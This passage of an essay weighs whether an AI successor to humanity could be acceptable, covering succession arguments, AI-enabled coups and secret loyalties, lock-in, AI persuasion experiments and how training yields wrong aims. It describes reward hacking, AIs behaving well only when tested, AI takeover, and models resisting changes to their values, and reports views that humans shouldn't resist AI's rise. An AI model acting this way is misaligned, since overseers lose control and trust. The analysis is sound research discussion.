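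Barnett uses the comparison with children more carefully. He would be happy to give unaligned AIs some control of the future, just as he would human children who didn't share his exact values. But parents share power with their children for decades, and no single child inherits the world. The comparison therefore supports giving AIs a say, but not lasting control.

### A test for arguments about succession

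Readers can check any argument for or against succession in four steps.

1. List the good and bad qualities that the argument gives each side without evidence.
2. Give the other side the equivalent quality, or find evidence that it can't have it.
3. Check whether the same side still wins.
4. If the argument is about a real decision, replace each assumed quality with the probability that the side will have it.

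Suppose someone argues that an AI should rule because it would never start a war. This reason would disappear if humans also never started wars, so the argument needs evidence that peaceful AIs are easier to build than a peaceful world order. Similarly, someone who argues that humans should rule because they could reflect for a thousand years before settling the galaxy needs evidence that human reflection would lead to a better outcome than an AI's, since an AI might be patient too.

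The fourth step can change the answer even when both ideals are attractive. Suppose an AI has a 30% chance of producing a future worth 90 and a 70% chance of one worth 2, while humans have a 20% chance of a future worth 85 and an 80% chance of one worth 5. The AI's expected value is 28.4 and the humans' is 21. If the AI's chance of the better future were 20%, its expected value would be 19.6, and humans would be the better choice.

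## Pessimism about humanity as an argument for a lower bar

Many people who would accept a mediocre successor do so because they think badly of humans. They have a point, since the parity bar falls as the human-led future looks worse. But pessimists can mean that humans are cruel, that AI will displace humans whatever they do, or that humans will waste the universe. People often conflate these claims, though each needs different evidence and lowers the bar by a different amount.

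| Argument | Premise about humans | Premise about the successor | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cruelty | Humans are cruel, and their minds are limited. | It would be less cruel or less limited. | Any improvement on humans is enough. |
| Displacement | Humans will lose control whatever anyone does. | It would create something of value. | Anything of value is a gain. |
| Waste | Humans who keep control will waste most of what is possible. | It could hardly do much worse. | Replacing humans costs little. |

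The same questions apply to all of these arguments. Would the successor lack the flaw, given that humans would build it and train it on their own record? Is replacing humanity the best remedy? And is the successor being compared with what humans would probably do, or only with an empty future?

### Cruel and limited humans

Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* quotes a post in which Daniel Faggella wrote that "if it's dumb apes forever thats a dumbass ending for earth life". Kulveit also describes how other people can turn shame about the treatment of animals and the environment into a claim that it would be fair for something better to replace humanity.

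Richard Sutton makes a milder complaint in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He thinks humanity's record is far from perfect, though perhaps the best there has been, and this makes him open to change. Patel replies that a Russian fed up with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change was being proposed, because the Bolshevik Revolution was also a change.

A successor might share human faults. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs are already nicer, friendlier and more reflective than people. That may be true of their conversation, but a chatbot has little power over the people it talks to, and humans are often cruellest to those who can't resist. Most people who buy cheap chicken do so because they want a cheap dinner and the chickens can't stop them, not because they hate chickens. An AI without malice could treat humans the same way if they kept it from getting something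 it wanted.

Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again* describes Oak Lab, a company Sutton co-founded to build agents that learn from their own experience rather than from people. Such an agent would pick up neither racism nor kindness from old books. According to NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), a report on a lecture he gave in Singapore, Sutton blames the dangers of AI on people and wants to change the world in which AIs live so that they see cooperation as natural. If he is right, humans have to fix their own world before they can expect a successor to behave better than they do.

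Replacement is also an odd remedy for most of these flaws. People could end factory farming by banning it or by making meat without animals. And an AI that doesn't eat or breathe has less reason than humans do to protect forests and seas.

Hans Moravec thought human limits came from evolution. In a 1995 interview recorded by Elon University, he said that people have Stone Age brains, suited to villages of up to 200 relatives and friends, but now live among millions of strangers. He mentioned two remedies: people could change themselves, or they could build robot children suited to the new conditions. In *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec*, he suggests letting machines do the work so that humans can return to something like their old way of life. Of these three remedies, only building robot children would replace humans.

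Even if the successor were less cruel, its future could still be worse. Suppose the human-led future contains good worth 12 and cruelty worth −4, for a total of 8. If the successor harms nobody but creates good worth only 3, its future is worth 5 less. An AI that covered a lifeless galaxy in solar panels would also never be cruel to anyone, so people who ask only for less cruelty are close to using the empty future as their baseline.

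Faggella himself asks for far more. In another remark that Kulveit quotes, he refers to a kind of being that is "above man as man is above rodents". Someone who wants that should set the bar very high. (It is also an unfortunate comparison, considering how people treat rodents.)

### Displacement whatever anyone does

In *Mind Children*, Moravec foresaw a world in which the human race had been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In his synopsis of a later book, *Robot*, he calls intelligent machines a near-term inevitability, barring cataclysms, because each step towards them is likely to benefit the people who make and use them. The machines would take over humanity's essential roles and could then "displace us from existence". (Truthdig credits this phrase to Sutton, who was probably quoting Moravec.)

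Moravec advised people to give the machines every advantage and "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He thought "tame" superintelligences might support humans in a comfortable retirement for a while, but that the future belonged to "wild" ones beyond human control. This didn't trouble him much because he saw the machines as humanity's children. He said in the 1995 interview, also in Elon University's collection, that robots would not mean human extinction any more than a new generation means the extinction of its parents. The two cases differ, though, because parents normally die of old age and their children are the same species.

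Sutton gave Patel an argument for inevitability in four steps:

1. No government or organisation can impose a single view of how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human-level intelligence, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

He concludes that either AI or "AI-enabled, augmented humans" will succeed today's humans. The future would still be human-led if people improved their own brains and kept the final say, so his conclusion doesn't show that human leadership will end.

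The fourth step needs more support too. Among humans, power doesn't go reliably to the most intelligent. The gap between humans and a superintelligence might be too large for this experience to be a guide, but then the argument depends on competition. The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Re: Moravec article available*, picked out a passage in which Moravec supplies that premise. Moravec thought that competitors and predators would keep improving, so anyone who wanted to survive in the long run would have to change in directions they hadn't chosen. If so, the successor's good values might last no longer than human control did.

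Patel accepted all four steps but still wanted to influence which AI came to power. He compared this to how parents can teach their children to be honest and to refuse to do harm, but don't have to plan their careers. Sutton thought it was "kind of aggressive" to insist on a particular future for the world, and that people should concentrate on their own goals and families. But he also said that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that succession is inevitable, because people can refuse a voluntary succession.

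Sutton's optimism varies as well. He told Patel that succession could have good or bad outcomes, but according to the Singapore report, he called the creation of superintelligent agents an "unalloyed good". Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that Sutton told a 2023 conference that people should treat some AIs more like citizens than tools, that keeping powerful AIs as slaves would be wrong, and that humans shouldn't resist their rise. The speakers in that session agreed that technological progress only appears inevitable, since history contains unforeseen downturns and individual decisions can matter.

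Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), in *The future of AI is already written*, give more evidence for inevitability. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, which barriers can delay but not stop. Inventors often make the same discovery independently. Charles Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France both discovered the modern process for smelting aluminium in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost identical telephones on the same day. The Aztecs and the Spanish had no contact for over 10,000 years, yet both had irrigation, street grids, currency, monarchs and tax officials.

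Barnett and colleagues conclude that machines will take over virtually all human jobs. They think people should welcome this, because it could bring cures, longer lives and great wealth, but they don't argue that AI should govern. Automating work would lead to AI succession only if people also lost control once nobody needed their labour, as *Gradual Disempowerment* argues they would.

Their examples are good evidence that someone would have invented the telephone without Bell, but much weaker evidence about what people do with an invention. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany developed jet engines independently in the late 1930s. The jet engine was probably coming whatever either man did, but it still mattered enormously which of their countries won the war.

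Barnett and colleagues accept that people can restrict a technology such as nuclear power, which has good substitutes, and think the real test is whether they can restrict one that lacks them, such as nuclear weapons. Yet only nine countries have nuclear weapons, and none has used one in war since 1945. Drago (2025) argues in *Technocalvinism* that people can choose to develop some technologies before others, and rejects the idea that technology determines everything.

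Even if succession were certain, the right baseline would be the AI future that would arrive by default, not an empty future. If that default is worth 2, a successor worth 1 is a loss, even though it is better than nothing. Certainty also wouldn't justify haste, just as the certainty that a forty-year-old patient will eventually die doesn't justify stopping treatment.

### Wasted potential

Bentham's Bulldog is the best source for the waste argument, though he doesn't conclude that just any AI successor would be good enough. By his guesses, the future humans would drift into is worth less than 1 on the 100-point scale, so it may seem that almost nothing could be lost by replacing them.

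But one point is small only in comparison with the other 99. If the best achievable future contained a trillion trillion good lives, one point would be worth ten billion trillion of them, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. And if the human-led future is worth 1 point, replacing it with a successor worth 0.1 would still lose nine-tenths of its value.

The successor could easily be that bad, because a target that humans miss is just as narrow for an AI. Bentham's Bulldog expects the values of both humans and unguided AIs to drift towards whatever spreads most efficiently, unless someone makes a strong effort to prevent it. His pessimism therefore supports a handover to carefully chosen, reflective AIs, but not to the AIs that competition would produce.

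If humans are going to waste 99% of what is possible, there is also enormous room to improve the human-led future. If the best possible future is worth 100, raising the human-led future from 1 to 3 would be better than handing over to a successor worth 2. Without a comparison of how difficult the two projects are, the expected waste supports both equally.

Pessimists should also allow that they might be wrong. Suppose someone is 90% confident that the human-led future is worth 0.8, but gives a 10% chance that it is worth 32.5, the top of the range that MacAskill and Trammell find reasonable. The expected value is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 32.5, or about 4, so her parity bar should be about five times her best guess.

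### When the successor is the danger

Some reasoning about doom is circular: advanced AI may destroy humanity, so the human-led future isn't worth much, so people should accept an AI successor that isn't very good. The danger from AI becomes a reason to lower the standard that AI has to meet.

The rule that people can't treat their own bad choices as fixed removes the circularity. As before, suppose a 20% risk of catastrophe makes the human-led future worth 8. Suppose also that AI causes most of that risk and that the companies building it offer a successor worth 8.5. If the companies could halve the risk by working more slowly and testing more, the human-led future would be worth 9, and their successor would fall short.

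Without this rule, any company could get a bad successor accepted by making the world more dangerous, since that would lower the bar.

For bystanders who can't make the companies slow down, the alternative really is worth 8, and they may be right to accept the successor. A family may likewise be right to pay a ransom, but the kidnapper can't defend the kidnapping by saying the family is better off for having paid.

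Builders usually answer that someone else would create the danger if they stopped. If this is true, one company acting alone might raise the value of the human-led future only from 8 to 8.1, and its successor would still pass. This is the best reply to the objection, and it may sometimes be correct. But if five companies each assume they can't change what the other four do, all five can excuse themselves for a risk they could remove together. They therefore owe the world a serious attempt at an agreement before they use the lower figure. A company that really can't influence its rivals still decides how good its own AI is, so its rivals' recklessness doesn't excuse it for building a worse one.

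Barnett and colleagues don't make this circular argument, since they expect automation to be good for people. But their essay comes from Mechanize, a company that wants to automate the whole economy, and they end it by inviting engineers to help "accelerate the inevitable". If the engineers would make a real difference, people have some influence over when full automation arrives. That influence is worth having because even a few years' delay would allow more testing.

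### When the pessimist is right

A pessimist can set a very low bar for the successor if humanity faces a danger that it can't avert and that doesn't come from the successor or its builders. One example is a rogue planet that is on course to hit Earth and too heavy to deflect, if machines could survive elsewhere and humans couldn't. Even a dull successor worth 1 would then be a gain.

Erler's point that a powerful friendly AI might also save humanity applies here, since an AI able to build a civilisation elsewhere might build habitats for people or carry frozen embryos. People may also despair too early. If those who declare humanity doomed are wrong one time in five, and a surviving humanity is worth 10, the human-led future is still worth 2, twice as much as the dull successor. Even when the bar is close to zero, people should choose the best successor they can build in the time left.

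### Why successionist ideas spread

Kulveit thinks successionist ideas spread because they comfort people who build AI while knowing it could end in disaster. These people may also grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread a future without any value, or fear ending up on the wrong side of history. They also grew up in a world where new technology mostly made life better. He expects this tension to be worst for people close to the development of advanced AI.

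People constantly recombine old ideas, and Kulveit thinks the combinations that relieve this tension will tend to spread whether or not they are true. The most comforting ones tell builders that they are heroes, that history is on their side and that the future will be good. Pessimism about humanity also relieves the tension, because losing humans is less sad if they are awful. So does the belief that displacement is certain, since nobody is then to blame for it. Kulveit adds that chatbot personas that claim to be conscious may help such ideas spread.

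Kulveit accuses successionists of sliding from "some succession could be good" to "the likely succession is good", and calls this a "motte-and-bailey", after a type of castle whose owners retreat to a strong tower only when attacked. The charge doesn't fit Bentham's Bulldog, who defends only a handover that meets strict conditions and warns against other kinds. It fits Sutton better, since he admits succession could turn out badly but also calls superintelligent agents an unalloyed good.

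Kulveit's account explains why people hold successionist beliefs, but that doesn't refute them, and he says himself that he is setting aside whether they are true. One could also tell an unflattering story about people who fear AI, who may enjoy knowing a terrible secret that others are too foolish to see. Such stories can be told about almost any belief, so they don't show that a belief is false.

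His account does weaken one kind of evidence for the belief, the fact that AI experts hold it. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that succession would be good, and then learn that an AI engineer is sure it would be. If engineers like her would believe this 30% of the time when it was true and 25% when it was false, your estimate should rise only to about 23%. You would still have to answer any arguments she gave.

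Most of the evidence about how common successionism is comes from impressions. At the New York symposium, Faggella told Brad Carson that he was "in probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Sigal Samuel reports in Vox that people from think tanks that shape US government policy also attended. She also describes support for effective accelerationism, or "e/acc", a movement that wants to develop AI as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen listed its thinkers among his "patron saints", and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, put "e/acc" in his social media profile. The movement's founder, Guillaume Verdon, has written that it has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", but someone who puts the label in a profile may want only faster technology and fewer rules. A useful survey would have to distinguish people who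 want AI to replace humanity from those who only expect it and those who just like fast progress.

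## How values could fail under human control

Even if AI always did exactly what people asked, the human-led future could go terribly wrong. A would-be dictator could use obedient AI to seize a country, a government could make its mistakes permanent, and well-meaning people could slowly come to want things they would once have found appalling. Each would be a value failure, an outcome in which the people in control pursue aims that make the future bad or waste most of its potential value.

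Such failures lower the parity bar, but they are a reason to prefer a successor only if succession would avoid them.

### Coups that need no soldiers

In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government sent tanks into Moscow to stop the country's reforms. The coup collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. Anyone who seizes power by force needs soldiers who will shoot, officials who will keep collecting taxes and engineers who will run the power grid. Any of these people can refuse, leak the plan or wait to see who wins.

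Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are concerned that AI could do all this work instead. A small group could then take power and hold it without persuading anyone. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) picks out the dangers they identify:

- A leader could make AI systems loyal to him personally instead of to his office. A president might, for example, order military robots that obey the president even when a court forbids it.
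- Someone could give an AI a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect. If that AI later helped to design its replacements, it might pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could keep the most capable AI for themselves, which would give them better strategists, hackers and weapons designers than anyone who might resist.

These dangers can combine. Suppose the head of an AI company secretly trains a model to be loyal to them, and the army, unaware of this, later buys the model to run its drones. The company's head may then be able to stage a coup just by ordering the drones to carry it out.

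A country or company could also come to dominate the world without a coup or an attack, by being the first to claim the solar system's unowned resources and using them to outgrow everyone else. Forethought points out that the Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth.

Forethought suggests several safeguards. Developers could train AI to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and could prevent even their own senior executives from tampering with it. Armies could buy AI from several suppliers, and more than one branch of government could oversee its use. But the leaders these safeguards restrain are often the people best placed to remove them, so the safeguards are most likely to work if people adopt them early, while leaders still need the cooperation of others.

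Safeguards against concentrated power can also conflict with other safety measures. For example, giving a single country or project a comfortable lead can slow a dangerous race, but it also concentrates power. Forethought therefore prefers a lead that several companies share under strong protections, or one held by a coalition of democracies or a global project.

Such a coup would leave humans in charge, so it counts against the human-led future. Suppose a tenth of the futures in which humanity survives are dictatorships worth 1, and the rest are worth 11. The average is then 10, the value assumed for h so far. Preventing every dictatorship would raise h to 11. With an 80% chance of survival, this would raise the parity bar from 8 to 8.8.

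Succession wouldn't remove this danger, because people could misuse their power when choosing the successor's aims. A coup could also end in AI succession that nobody chose. A commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that plotters would have to trust their AI to seize power for them and couldn't easily use other humans to keep it in check, so a misaligned AI could take power for itself.

### How a regime could become permanent

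A bad regime does limited damage to the long-run future if it eventually falls. Stalin died in 1953, and three years later his successor Nikita Khrushchev denounced him. AI might remove most of the causes that ended past regimes. The result would be lock-in, a state in which a set of values or rulers can no longer be displaced.

| What has ended past regimes | How AI could prevent it |
|---|---|
| The ruler dies | AI systems go on following the ruler's instructions, or medicine keeps the ruler alive |
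| Heirs have different ideas | Loyal AIs replace heirs, and their makers can copy them exactly |
| People rebel or officials stop obeying | AI watches everyone, and robots do the work of police and officials |
| A rival state wins a war | The regime rules the world, or has weapons that no rival can match |

*Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, describes how a regime could use AI to preserve its values. The regime could store those values digitally, in as much detail as it liked. Written constitutions are vague, and later generations reinterpret them, but an AI that understood what the founders meant could settle disputes as they would have done. The regime could keep many copies of this AI in different places and regularly compare them, using the others to correct an error in any one copy. AI systems that the regime checked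 in the same way would enforce the rules. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think such an institution could last for millions of years, or even trillions.

A regime could last far longer if it became very stable, even if not perfectly so. A regime with a 1% chance of falling each year has about one chance in 23,000 of surviving for a thousand years. If AI reduced the yearly chance to one in a million, the regime would have a 99.9% chance of surviving that long and an even chance of surviving for about 690,000 years.

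Nobody can test such figures, and even people who take lock-in seriously regard the case for it as incomplete. Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”* treats lock-in as one of the weakest parts of the blog's argument that this century could decide the far future, and calls the blog's main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy". Regimes have always had causes of collapse that their founders didn't foresee, and an AI-run regime could too, such as a design flaw shared by every copy.

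People who lock in bad values need not be dictators. If a world government in 1700 had been able to make its laws permanent, slavery might still be legal today, and the members of that government might have thought they were protecting civilisation.

One check is to give important laws an expiry date. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should lapse after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living generation. Forethought's more practical example is Intelsat, a multilateral project to build the first global communications satellite network. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

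Forethought adds that expiry dates could be set by the amount of computation done instead of by years. This makes sense if AIs do most of the thinking, because a society could then have the equivalent of centuries of argument in a single year. But expiry dates only work if nobody has enough power to ignore them, so they depend on the same division of power that prevents coups.

Values could be locked in just as easily under AI succession, since the techniques for preserving a dictator's values would also preserve an AI's. It might even be easier, because a successor wouldn't have to keep a human ruler alive or satisfied.

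### Values outside familiar conditions

Keeping power divided and laws open to revision helps only if people's judgment stays sound. Value corruption occurs when manipulation, power or unfamiliar conditions change people's values in ways they would reject on careful reflection. In 2018 the computer engineer Wei Dai argued that even AI that tries to help people could cause it.

Dai compared human values with machine-learning systems, which tend to work well on inputs like those they were trained on but can fail badly on others. An image-recognition system may recognise thousands of ordinary photographs of buses and then label one an ostrich after someone changes a few pixels. Researchers call inputs that exploit such weaknesses "adversarial examples". Evolution and upbringing gave people values that work tolerably well in familiar situations. Dai saw no reason to expect these values to be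 reliable elsewhere, and came to suspect that people behave sensibly only in a small region of possible situations, surrounded by others in which they behave badly.

One of his examples is a computer game in which creatures that seem sentient have evolved by accident. Is it all right to switch the game off? Does it matter whether you save it first, if you never mean to restart it? What if identical creatures are living in another copy of the game on the same computer? Few people have reliable instincts about this. Leaving the game running may also be wrong, because it could use up resources that would do more good elsewhere.

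Dai described several ways in which helpful AI could push people out of the region where their values work:

- It could give them power so quickly that their moral development couldn't keep up.
- It could offer them pleasures that they can't resist, like much stronger versions of today's video games and social media.
- It could search for whatever people most want and end up finding the weaknesses in their values.
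- It could answer a sincere request for moral advice with arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

Other people would also use AI to change your values on purpose. Dai thought attackers would have an advantage, because they can easily measure success. An AI built to get you to give money to its owner can try a thousand approaches and see which ones work. An AI that protects you has to distinguish manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows how to define that difference precisely. You could avoid manipulation by cutting yourself off from everyone else, but then other people couldn't correct your mistakes.

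AI researchers who discussed this with Dai mostly accepted that people have such weaknesses but disagreed about how serious they are. Some pointed out that humans can reason explicitly and notice when a situation is strange. Explicit reasoning has worked in conditions very different from those in which it evolved, as when people figured out how to land on the Moon. Instinct can also restrain reasoning. If a grand theory of society implies that you should kill a whole class of people, your horror at the idea is a good reason to doubt the theory.

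Dai agreed that instinct and reasoning can check each other. But sometimes both go wrong together, as when people reason their way to what they already want. Nazism and cults show that even human manipulators can defeat both, and a much better manipulator would probably do so more often.

He also suggested letting AI learn its ultimate goals from idealised humans, such as simulated people living in a safe and familiar environment. The AI would learn from real people too, but could stop relying on them if their values became corrupted. But an AI that can decide when people's wishes no longer count has the final say, so this safeguard would protect human values by giving up human control. Milder safeguards include AI designed to help people clarify what they want, and default settings that discourage manipulation.

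Under AI succession, people's values could still be corrupted, but this would matter less for the long-run future because people would no longer steer it. It could matter a great deal before the handover, though, since a persuasive AI might talk people into giving up control. The successor's own values might also fail in unfamiliar conditions.

### Experiments on AI persuasion

AI is already more persuasive than expert humans, at least in written conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) found this across four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

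In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100. They then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a human or an AI who tried to persuade them, and rated the proposal again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers didn't tell participants whether their partner was human. They used six AI models from four companies and told each one to persuade by providing information.

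| Human persuaders | Shift they caused, compared with the control group | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary people | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had chosen the proposals, done about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Afterwards, 43 of them were coached in two four-hour sessions with a tool that showed them what the AI would have written in their place. They still lost to the AI by 4.1 points. The AI normally sent 294-word replies within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. It lost its advantage over the coached debaters only when Hackenburg and colleagues limited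 it to roughly the debaters' length and speed.

The AI's advantage probably came from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt a partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate. These results support Dai's concern about wrong but persuasive arguments.

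In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

These effects fall far short of lasting corruption of values. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted the participants in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation.

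The experiments also measured policy opinions, which people can change without changing what they ultimately care about. Someone who decides to support a building programme after hearing new facts about housing may have the same values as before. And a change is corruption only if the person would reject it on careful reflection, which nobody tested.

But participants usually discussed a proposal with a stranger for 15 minutes. Many people talk to chatbots every day, and future generations may do so from early childhood. Nobody knows whether the small effects that last would add up over thousands of conversations. If they did, a company could shift a whole society's opinions by choosing which positions its AI argues for, even if everyone had equal access to it.

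Persuasion has some natural limits. A persuader has to reach people and hold their attention, and on most questions rival persuaders will argue the other side. But rivals only help when someone wants to argue the other side. If every company's AI encouraged people to spend more time with AI, competition between the companies wouldn't help.

### Digital minds that nobody protects

Values could fail through neglect, even without manipulation or a dictator. Suppose future companies run a trillion digital workers for the benefit of ten billion very happy people, and only the people can vote. The workers can suffer, and their lives are slightly bad. If each person's life is worth 10 and each worker's is worth −0.5, the people add 100 billion and the workers subtract 500 billion, for a total of −400 billion.

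People might let AI systems suffer because they don't know which ones can, or because they would rather not find out. The systems' owners would have a financial reason to believe that none can. Obedient AI wouldn't prevent cruelty, since it would run a factory farm efficiently if its owner asked it to. Cruelty could also spread to other planets if settlers took factory farms with them. Farms in another star system would be hard to inspect, since even a radio message would take years to arrive.

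Law is the most obvious check. Forethought suggests giving AIs a right to good treatment, and perhaps ownership of themselves, so that companies would have to pay them. This would be good for its own sake if AIs have moral status, and well-treated AIs would also have less reason to rebel. But a country that did this alone would make its industry more expensive than its rivals', and compliance with an international agreement would be very hard to verify. Forethought also thinks people don't yet know enough to decide which rights AIs should have, so the first laws should be temporary. Countries could also delay settling space until they had agreed on rules for it.

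Treating workers well might also cost little, if engineers could build them to enjoy their lives without making them less productive. Neglect is worst where good treatment is expensive and the victims can't complain.

An AI successor might understand digital minds better than humans do, particularly if it were conscious itself. But it could run a trillion unhappy workers for its own projects, or neglect beings unlike itself, such as animals and humans. Being the same kind of being as the victims is a weak safeguard, since humans have enslaved other humans.

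### Whether other people's values are good enough

All these dangers would be easier to bear if people could count on each other's values being roughly right. In *An Even Deeper Atheism* (2024), Joe Carlsmith asks whether a common argument against trusting AI would also condemn most humans. The argument is closely associated with the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and goes roughly like this:

1. Value is fragile. A future that had everything except consciousness, or everything except an aversion to endless repetition, would be worth almost nothing.
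2. Slightly different values agree in ordinary cases but recommend very different things when someone pursues them to the limit.
3. Some very powerful agent will eventually pursue its values to the limit across the reachable universe.
4. An AI whose values are slightly wrong would therefore produce an almost worthless future.

The argument that small differences in values become ruinous with enough power applies to humans as well as AIs. Some of Carlsmith's friends think it would be fine to repeat the best possible experience forever, which is one of Yudkowsky's examples of a ruined future. Classical utilitarians and negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, both want to help a sick child. But with unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. If small differences are ruinous, most humans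 are like paperclip maximisers to one another. Even reading a good book may change your values slightly, so you could trust only your present self.

Carlsmith doesn't accept this conclusion. He thinks many humans would produce futures far better than paperclips, and that each step of the argument is open to question. But he says anyone who uses the argument against AI has to explain why it doesn't apply to people.

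One explanation is shared human nature. Humans have similar bodies, brains and childhoods, so they might agree after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this a strong and convenient hypothesis that nobody has defended properly, and Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that most people would converge. Another human's values are probably closer to yours than an AI's would be, but how much closer depends on what AIs learn from human writing. Nobody has shown how close they need to be.

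Another reply is that many human wants have limits, so people could leave distant galaxies to those who care about them. But if limited wants make humans safer, engineers could try to give AIs limited wants too.

Pluralism and division of power challenge the third step, since the argument is most frightening if a single agent gets everything. Ordinary population growth fills the world with people whose values differ from yours, and hardly anyone considers this a catastrophe, because people can trade, share and leave each other alone. But dividing power doesn't automatically create more value. Suppose 100 groups each value their own ideal use of the universe at 100 and any other group's at 1. If one group is chosen at random to rule, each group's expected value is 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. If they all get equal shares instead, and value grows in proportion to resources, each group is certain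 to get 1.99, which removes the risk but doesn't raise the average.

If instead a group could get 60 of its 100 points from 1% of the universe, equal shares would be worth about 61 points to each group. Dividing the universe is therefore most valuable when people's wants have limits. It also makes coups and lock-in harder.

Carlsmith's question can also make people less afraid of AI. If you believe that a stranger with somewhat different values could still produce a good future, you have some reason to doubt that every small flaw in an AI's values would be fatal. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that strange AI motives are a serious danger, but less worrying than Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares think, especially in AIs of intermediate ability. If small differences are ruinous, however, almost everyone should expect little from a human-led future shaped by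 someone else's values, and no more from an AI successor.

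## How values could fail under AI succession, and which risk is greater

An AI successor's aims would come largely from its training. Companies repeatedly reward or penalise an AI's behaviour and hope this produces the aims they intend, since they don't program those aims directly. If training produces different aims and the AI later gains control, those aims could shape the whole future.

### How an AI could end up with the wrong aims

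Training can give an AI values its trainers didn't intend, because they can only reward what they can detect. Suppose a company trains an AI on programming tasks and uses an automatic checker to decide whether each program works. The AI can earn the reward by writing a working program or by tampering with the checker, which researchers call "reward hacking". If tampering succeeds often enough, the AI may come to care about high scores instead of working programs.

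An AI might also behave well in tests but badly once it has power. It might have learned to do whatever its supervisors would approve of, which works well only while it has supervisors. Or it might have had bad aims all along and behaved well only when it noticed that someone was testing it.

Some aims do no harm until an AI has enormous resources. For example, an AI might want people to rate its help highly. With ordinary customers, the easiest way to get high ratings is usually to be helpful, so it would behave almost exactly like an AI that wants people's lives to go well, and nobody could discover the difference by watching it answer customers' questions. But with the resources of a galaxy, it could build trillions of simple minds that do nothing but give it top ratings.

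### What AI models prefer when they have to choose

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure what AI models value. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot" or "AIs gain the legal right to own property". They showed these in pairs to 23 language models and asked which state each model would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They also swapped the order of the options, since a model might favour whichever came first.

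From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how strongly the model prefers it. Each outcome has an average utility μ and a variance σ², and the chance that the model picks x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) ÷ √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x's average is 0.6 higher than y's and both variances are 0.18, the fraction is 0.6 ÷ 0.6 = 1, so the model should pick x about 84% of the time. No set of utilities would fit the answers of a model that preferred x to y, y to z and z to x.

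The fit was better for more capable models. The largest ones preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A in fewer than 1% of the triples that Mazeika and colleagues sampled. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, they named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

Some of the preferences were troubling. OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. More capable models were also more opposed to future changes in their values. But they tended to dislike outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, though there were exceptions.

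The exchange rates are easy to misread because a rate of ten to one could come from a strong bias, or from a slight bias in a model whose preferences hardly depend on how many people die. Mazeika and colleagues calculated the rates by fitting curves of the form U(N) = a × ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives, a measures how much that number affects the model's preferences, and b measures how much the model favours the group. If two groups have the same a but their values of b differ by 0.23, the exchange rate is about 1.26 to 1 when a is 1, and about 10 to 1 when a is 0.1. Either trait would be terrible in a ruler, but engineers would have to fix them differently.

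The choices were also hypothetical, and the models are old. Mazeika and colleagues say their results don't show that models actively resist changes to their values, and they had some success in changing those values. When they trained a model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its political bias fell, including in scenarios outside its training.

They also found that more capable models had more similar preferences. They suspect this is because companies train them on much the same text. If so, people who used several companies' AIs to check one another might miss errors that all the AIs share.

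### Narrow training with broad effects

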